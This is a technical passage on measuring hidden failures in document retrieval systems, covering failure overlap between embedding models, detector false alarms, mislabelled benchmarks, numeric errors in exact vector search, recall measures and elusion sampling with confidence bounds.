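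Two embedding models are likely to have even more failures in common. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, compared 33 search methods. For each method, they took the 10% of queries on which it ranked the first relevant document lowest, then measured the overlap between methods as

J = (queries in both sets) / (queries in either set)

On MS MARCO, J was about 0.5 among general-purpose and instruction-trained embedding models. In a test of 1,000 queries, each model's hardest set would contain 100, and two models with a J of 0.5 would share about 67 of them, compared with about ten by chance.

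Such overlap makes agreement much less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 searches fail, and two methods return the same top text for 810 of the 900 successful ones. If the methods have different weaknesses, they might also agree on ten of the failed searches, so 10 of the 820 searches with agreement would be failures, or 1.2%. If the methods share most of their weaknesses and agree on 70 failed searches, 70 of 880 would be failures, or 8.0%. That is close to the 10% failure rate for all searches, so the operator would learn very little from agreement.

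Two methods with different designs can still share weaknesses. SPLADE-v3, which weights individual words instead of using a single dense vector, struggled with many of the same queries as the embedding models. Low overlap isn't always a good sign, because a poor second search will often disagree with a good one that succeeded. On MS MARCO, the three methods with the least overlap were also the three worst. Velev and Spitz recommend measuring the overlap before combining methods, which requires test queries with known answers.

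### How many alarms are correct?

Even a fairly good detector can raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 searches fail, and a detector catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful searches. It catches 60 failures, misses 40, and raises 900 × 0.05 = 45 false alarms, so 57% of its alarms are correct.

The proportions depend heavily on how often searches fail:

| Failed searches per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Silent failures |
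|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 20% | 8 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% | 40 |
| 400 | 240 | 30 | 89% | 160 |

Most alarms are false when failures are rare. As failures become common, an alarm is usually correct, but a search without an alarm is also more likely to have failed. In the last row, 160 of the 730 searches without an alarm failed, or 22%.

Most of the detectors in this section are worse than the one in the example. If the confidence scores of successful and failed searches follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.91 to catch 60% of failures with 5% false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.856 would catch about 44% of failures, and one with 0.706 would catch about 19%. The score gap, which has an AUROC of 0.608 for BGE on BRIGHT, would catch only about 10%. These are rough estimates because real scores don't follow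 bell curves exactly.

False alarms also add up when an agent searches repeatedly. If the false alarm rate is 5% and errors are independent, an agent that makes ten successful searches has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the program does after an alarm. If it runs an additional keyword search, 45 false alarms take a fraction of a second in total. If it withholds the answer, 45 people don't get an answer that the search had found. A second attempt may not fix many failed searches, though. In Bacellar's system, an additional pass with a language-model judge fixed 27 of 203 failed searches on MuSiQue.

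### When the test itself is wrong

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which searches failed. Many tests count a search as failed if it returns none of the documents that the dataset's makers marked as relevant. But nobody reads every document in a large collection, so some documents that contain the answer are left unmarked.

*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters don't react to other sugars. The search returned a document explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose. The dataset listed this document as irrelevant, although the document it marked as relevant contained the same passage word for word. Under these labels, a model would lose a point for answering correctly and gain one for declining to answer.

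Kochergin and Konovalov measured how often this happens with 858 questions from the RECOR dataset. For each of four search methods, they examined the searches that returned no marked document in the top five. The language model phi-4 judged whether the results contained the answer anyway, and Claude Opus 5.5 checked a sample without seeing the labels. The last two columns show how often the label "failed" was correct, excluding partial answers.

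| Search method | Ranking quality | Searches labelled "failed" | Label correct (phi-4) | Label correct (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, latest question only | 0.18 | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Keywords, with the conversation | 0.44 | 35% | 44% | 62% |
| Several expanded keyword searches | 0.55 | 23% | 18% | 23% |
| The same plus embedding search | 0.59 | 18% | 10% | 21% |

The failure label becomes less reliable as search improves, because a good search that misses the marked document often finds another text with the answer, while a poor search usually finds nothing useful.

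Language models may be too lenient as judges, so the researchers also gave the results to a small Qwen model. It answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly when phi-4 had judged that the answer was in the results, and 23% to 30% when phi-4 had judged that it wasn't. Without any documents, it answered only 1% of the first group correctly. The problem also appeared on MTRAG, a dataset labeled by people. There, the "failed" label was correct for 72% of searches with the weakest method and 50% with the two strongest.

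Such errors can make a good detector look bad. Suppose 200 searches are labeled as failed, but 100 of them found the answer in an unmarked text. A perfect detector would flag only the other 100, so it would be scored as catching 50% of failures. In Kochergin and Konovalov's tests, the faulty labels lowered the AUROC by up to 0.19 for a model's own estimate of whether it could answer.

The choice of labels can also make the worse detector look better. With keyword search that used the conversation, the top score, adjusted for differences between subject areas, beat a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's estimate by 0.11 under the dataset's labels, but lost by 0.17 when phi-4's judgments replaced them. This makes sense because the dataset's labels record whether the search found one particular document, which the search's own scores are well suited to predict. A model that reads the results can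 recognise an answer in any document, but under these labels that counts as an error if the search missed the particular document.

Several of the scores reported above may therefore be wrong. Veselý and colleagues also defined success by marked pages, so some of the trained predictor's large lead over the language-model judge may come from the labels. Holdcroft and colleagues' AUROCs for successful searches have the same weakness, and Kochergin and Konovalov cite earlier work that found unmarked copies of relevant documents in BRIGHT. The test of answer accuracy is less affected because GPT-4o judged the answers themselves, and the gap's advantage was smaller in that test. Chandradevan and colleagues' agent experiments are also less affected because the researchers removed every passage that contained the answer, marked or not.

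Kochergin and Konovalov recommend using models from more than one family to judge whether each set of results contains the answer. They suggest first testing these judges on results from unrelated questions, where phi-4 wrongly found the answer in 4% of cases and one smaller model in 31%. Researchers who still rely on marked documents can check a sample of "failed" searches by hand for each search method and publish how many had really failed.

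## How can hidden failures be measured across a whole index?

A detector that runs during a search must judge each search quickly, often from the scores alone. An audit can take days, compare the search with slower and more thorough methods, and estimate how often searches of the whole index fail. The three kinds of failure call for different tests:

| Step | Index misses | Ranking misses | Absent answers |
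|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat sampled queries with exact search | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Judge whether the nearest texts are relevant | Shows which ones matter | Possible signs | Possible signs |
| 3. Search for texts that are certainly in the store | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Read a random sample of what the search did not return | Yes | Yes | Only limits how many relevant texts there could be |

### Repeating queries with exact search

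The auditor draws a random sample of real queries and runs each one twice with the same filters, once with the normal approximate search and once with exact search. The index missed any vector that exact search returns but approximate search does not.

The number of queries that lost all or nearly all of their neighbours matters more than average recall. Such queries can be rare, so a small sample may miss them. If 1% of queries lose all their neighbours, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. This step is less necessary for an index with a recall guarantee for each query, such as PQR-Search, but the other steps are just as necessary.

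### Can exact search be wrong?

Even exact search can return the wrong vectors, because computers store numbers with limited precision and range. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Errpedia*, built a test collection of 22,501 vectors and 1,616 queries to expose these errors. They computed the ten nearest vectors for each query without rounding, then ran the queries on 20 databases and software libraries set to exact search. All 20 returned some wrong sets of ten. SciPy, a scientific library, returned the fewest, 74, while pgvector returned 359, Faiss 841 and MongoDB 904.

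Many of the errors came from rounding. Embeddings are often stored as 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Suppose a query is at (0, 0) and two texts are at (10,000, 1) and (10,000, 1.5). Their squared distances from the query are 100,000,001 and 100,000,002.25. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the computer stores both distances as 100,000,000. If only one place is left in the top k, the search may return the farther text instead of the nearer one. Such ties are rarer with 64-bit numbers, but SciPy still returned the wrong vector when two squared distances of about 1.7 quadrillion differed by 0.001.

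Other errors came from overflow, which happens when a number is too large to store. The limit for 32-bit numbers is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Faiss sometimes calculates the squared distance between a query q and a text x as

|q|² + |x|² − 2(q · x)

Suppose q and x are identical and have four coordinates of 10¹⁹ each. Each coordinate's square is 10³⁸, which the computer can store, but the squares add up to 4 × 10³⁸, which it records as infinity. The formula then subtracts infinity from infinity, which is undefined, although the true distance is 0. In one test, the collection held ten exact copies of the query, and Faiss returned none of them. In a smaller version of the test, Faiss found all ten when the researchers made it subtract the coordinates directly.

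Deng and colleagues built their queries to provoke such errors, so their counts don't measure how often the errors happen in ordinary use. The researchers accept that the effect there may be small. They also tested only squared Euclidean distance, with vectors of 128 numbers. Many text search systems scale every vector to length 1, which keeps squared distances between 0 and 4 and rules out this kind of overflow. Rounding can still swap two texts with almost identical scores, so an auditor shouldn't count such swaps as serious misses. A list with fewer than k results deserves more attention. In one case, Milvus returned nine results instead of ten because it treated a very large distance as an empty place in the list.

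### Which missed neighbours matter?

Comparing the two searches counts every missed neighbour, including irrelevant texts that happened to lie close to the query. Kuffo and colleagues propose two measures that avoid this. For semantic recall, a person or a language model judges which of the k nearest texts from exact search are relevant:

semantic recall = relevant nearest texts that approximate search returned / all relevant nearest texts

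Tolerant recall needs no judgments. It counts a missed neighbour as found if a returned text scores almost as high, for example no more than 1% lower. Each returned text can count for only one neighbour.

tolerant recall = nearest texts returned or replaced / k

Suppose exact search returns five texts with scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.701, 0.700 and 0.699, and only the first two are relevant. Two approximate searches return these scores instead:

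| | Scores returned | Index recall | Semantic recall | Tolerant recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search X | 0.90, 0.85, 0.698, 0.697, 0.696 | 2/5 | 2/2 | 5/5 |
| Search Y | 0.90, 0.701, 0.700, 0.699, 0.698 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

Ordinary index recall favours search Y, although Y lost a relevant text and X lost only irrelevant ones.

The researchers tested the measures on MS MARCO with 250 questions, k = 100 and ScaNN, a partition index. They used Gemini 2.5 to judge which texts were relevant.

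| Relevant texts among the 100 nearest | Index recall | Semantic recall | Tolerant recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 0.762 | 0.903 | 0.859 |
| 20 to 79 | 0.903 | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| 80 or more | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.991 |

Index recall counts the largest number of harmless misses when few of the nearest texts are relevant. The irrelevant texts then have nearly equal scores, so small errors determine which of them the search returns. A test on Thai documents gave a similar result, with an index recall of 0.75 and a semantic recall of 0.85.

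But not all of the misses were harmless. On questions with fewer than 20 relevant texts, where there were fewer others to replace a missing one, the index still lost about 10% of those texts on average, compared with 2% on questions with 80 or more.

Both measures can be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with Gemini on 91.1% of the sampled judgments, so some labels depend on the judge. Tolerant recall can miss a real loss if the embedding model gives most texts similar scores. With a tolerance of 1%, an irrelevant text scoring 0.845 can replace a relevant one scoring 0.850 without lowering tolerant recall.

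Semantic recall is also undefined when none of the nearest texts is relevant, as happened with three of the 250 questions. Kuffo and colleagues leave such questions out of the score but recommend inspecting them. Either the store has no answer or the answer ranks too low to be among the nearest texts, and exact search can't show which.

### Searching for texts that are certainly there

To find ranking misses, the auditor needs questions whose answers are in the store. The auditor can choose stored texts and write a question for each in different words, or plant texts, such as a log entry about an invented theft, and remove them after the test. If exact search finds the text in the top k but the normal search doesn't, the index missed it. If neither finds it, the text ranks too low.

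The auditor should report results separately by language, topic and age, because an average can hide a group of texts that the search often misses. Suppose a search finds 931 of 950 English texts and 25 of 50 Arabic ones. It finds 95.6% of the texts overall but only half of the Arabic ones. Fifty texts are enough to reveal a problem this large, though the true rate for Arabic could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Grouping by age can reveal misses among old texts that updates have cut off from the rest of a graph index, or among new texts added after the last tuning.

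The test should also count a text as correct only if it answers the question. The benchmark for the materials-science catalogue accepted any passage about the right program, so its developers overlooked the loss of 22 installation pages.

Questions written from stored texts are usually easier than real ones. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology with 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the faculty's documents and 322 collected from students in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8, with "Session end date?" a typical example.

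| Search method | Right source in top five: generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, in the ChromaDB database | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Embeddings, in the Qdrant database | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Embeddings and keywords, in Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% |

Adding keyword search helped with the long generated questions but not with the students' short ones, so a developer who tested only on generated questions would have picked a slower system with no benefit to students. Even the students' results look better than they are, because a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would also have scored 54.5%.

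The last column leaves out 157 of the students' questions, or 49%, because no single page or document in the collection answered them. Some needed live or personal information and others were too vague. A test built from stored texts contains no such questions, so it can't show when the collection lacks an answer. Real questions can show this, and Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100 of them before launch. A survey is still only a rough guide to what people ask once a system is running. Kucia and Gawlik note that the students may have written unusually short questions because they were filling in a form.

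### Predicting which names a search will miss

An auditor can't write a question for every stored text. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, try to predict from an embedding alone whether searches will find it. Their method, Argus, deals with entities, meaning people, places and other things with names:

1. They drew a large random sample of entities from Wikidata, a database of linked facts, and embedded the first paragraph of each one's Wikipedia article.
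2. As queries, they used the embeddings of other entities that Wikidata links to it. For a church called St. Martin's, one such query was Romanesque architecture.
3. For each query, they ranked the entity against 799 random ones that had no direct link to the query.
4. They calculated the share of these queries for which the entity reached the top 50, and called it the retrieval probability score.
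5. They trained a small statistical model to predict this score from the entity's embedding.

An entity that reaches the top 50 for two of its ten queries scores 0.2. Ranking the texts at random would give an average of 50/800, or about 0.06. Contriever, an older embedding model, averaged only about 0.11.

Across eight embedding models, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.78. With the scores divided into low, medium and high, the predictions fell into the right band for 66% to 80% of entities. Those percentages overstate how good the predictions are for models that give most entities low scores, because always predicting "low" would also be right most of the time. With the three bands weighted equally, the predictions correctly identified an average of 50% to 66% of the entities in a band, compared with 33% for guessing.

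The researchers then used the predictions to improve searches. They added Wikipedia passages about names with a predicted score below 0.3 to copies of the documents, and indexed the copies alongside the originals. Average ranking quality rose by 1.7 to 6.8 points out of 100 on three benchmarks. But the predictions didn't always narrow the problem down. Argus flagged 95% of the names in BRIGHT's documents when the search model was BGE-M3, and 57% when it was ReasonIR.

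A low score isn't always a failure, either. The queries are paragraphs about related subjects instead of questions, and a search for Romanesque architecture doesn't have to return every Romanesque church. The method also relies on Wikipedia, which has no articles about most of the people and projects named in a company's logs. Taghavi and colleagues' predictions are therefore more useful for choosing which texts to test than for estimating how often searches fail.

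### Sampling what the search did not return

To estimate how much relevant material a search has missed, an auditor has to read some of the texts it didn't return. Lawyers do this when they search a company's files for documents they must hand over to the other side. They run an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the documents that the search or the reviewers rejected. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, where an order required the plaintiff to redo part of its email search and run an elusion test.

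Rechecking the documents a search returned is no substitute for sampling the ones it left out. In August 2026, a US federal court refused to make defendants re-review the documents they had marked as relevant because, in the court's words, such a review "cannot identify whether documents are missing" (Berman, 2026, *A Request for "Three-Strata Validation" Was Denied*). Both sides had already agreed to sample the rejected documents.

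Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove mathematically that an auditor who reads only the returned records cannot tell whether the search missed relevant ones. A search could return the same records from two collections even if every unreturned record is irrelevant in one and relevant in the other.

Suppose an auditor reads 300 random records from a million that the search did not return, and none is relevant. If a share p of the million were relevant, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

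(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unread records are relevant, but if there are a million unread records, about 10,000 relevant ones could still be among them.

| Unread records sampled | Relevant ones found | 95% upper limit | Relevant records that could remain in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
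| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 16,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 100 |

A random sample of unread logs can contain nothing relevant even when the search missed most of the relevant logs. In an earlier example, 400 of a million logs were relevant, and the auditor found 30 of them and left the other 370 unread. A random sample of 300 unread logs would have a 90% chance of containing none of those 370.

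Ruling out 100 or more relevant records in a million takes a random sample of about 29,500, and there is a limit to how much a cleverer choice of records can reduce that number. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit for any method that is wrong at most 5% of the time and passes a clean collection at least 95% of the time. In this example, such a method must read at least 9,000 previously unread records on average if none is relevant, even if it uses what it has already read to choose each new record.

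Auditors can read more records from groups where they suspect misses, such as those just below the cut-off. This makes finding a miss more likely but can raise the upper limit on total misses. Suppose an auditor reads 300 records, with 250 from the 50,000 that ranked just below the cut-off and 50 from the other 950,000. If none is relevant, about 68,000 relevant records could remain, because a sample of 50 is too small to rule out many misses in the larger group.

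Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the limit. If reviewers recognise only 80% of relevant records, the auditor must divide the limit by 0.8, which raises it from 10,000 records to about 12,400.

### From missed records to recall

An upper limit on missed records doesn't reveal what share of the relevant ones the search found. For that, the auditor also needs to know how many relevant records it returned. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a search returns 30,000. The auditor reads 300 of the other 70,000 and finds none relevant, so at most 853 relevant sentences are missing. The auditor also reads 500 of the returned sentences and finds 100 relevant, which means that the search returned at least 4,983 relevant ones. With 95% confidence in both limits together,

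recall ≥ 4,983 / (4,983 + 853) = 85.4%

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post for legal search specialists, likewise recommends sampling the documents reviewers have already read. This doesn't contradict the court, which wanted to know whether documents were missing rather than what share the search had found.

Legal teams have often used a fixed sample of 2,399 documents. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), that is enough to estimate the share of relevant documents among the unread ones to within two percentage points. If a million documents are unread, two percentage points is 20,000 documents. If none of the 2,399 is relevant, the upper limit on relevant documents left unread falls to about 1,250, which could still be most of the relevant documents if there are few. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors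 and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately such samples can measure recall.

Sampling works best when many records are relevant, as in a search for every refusal in an agent's logs. It is almost useless for finding the one note that contains a password, since a random sample of 300 notes from a million would include it only 0.03% of the time. For questions with a single answer, searching for planted or chosen texts is far more informative. When a sample includes a relevant record, the auditor can check its rank in an exact search to see whether the index missed it or it ranked too low.

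### When to repeat an audit

A new embedding model or a new way of splitting documents changes the vectors, so the auditor has to repeat every step. New index settings, rapid growth or many deletions mainly affect which vectors the index reaches, so repeating the comparison with exact search may be enough. The auditor also needs new test questions for new kinds of queries or documents, such as a first batch of Arabic files.

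The auditor also has to rerun exact search after the collection changes, because saved results go out of date. If a new text is closer to a query than one of the ten saved neighbours, a perfect search will return it and appear to have a recall of only 0.9. Tolerant recall is less affected, because the new text's score is high enough for it to count in place of the one it displaced.

After developers use an audit to fix the search, they need a fresh sample to measure the new version. Suppose the 300 unread records include two relevant ones in Arabic, and the developers adjust the search until it returns both. Checking the same 300 records again would show no misses, but only because the developers had used them to make the change. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the 95% limit holds only if the developers settle the design before anyone sees the labels. The old sample can still guide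 improvements.

Developers who want to compare several designs can avoid some of this work by choosing them all in advance. For a single design, an auditor needs to read a sample of 299 unread records and find none relevant to show that at most 1% of all the unread records are relevant. For ten nested versions of a search, such as ten different cut-offs, the auditor needs to read 528 for each, and the developers can then pick any version that passes without drawing another sample.
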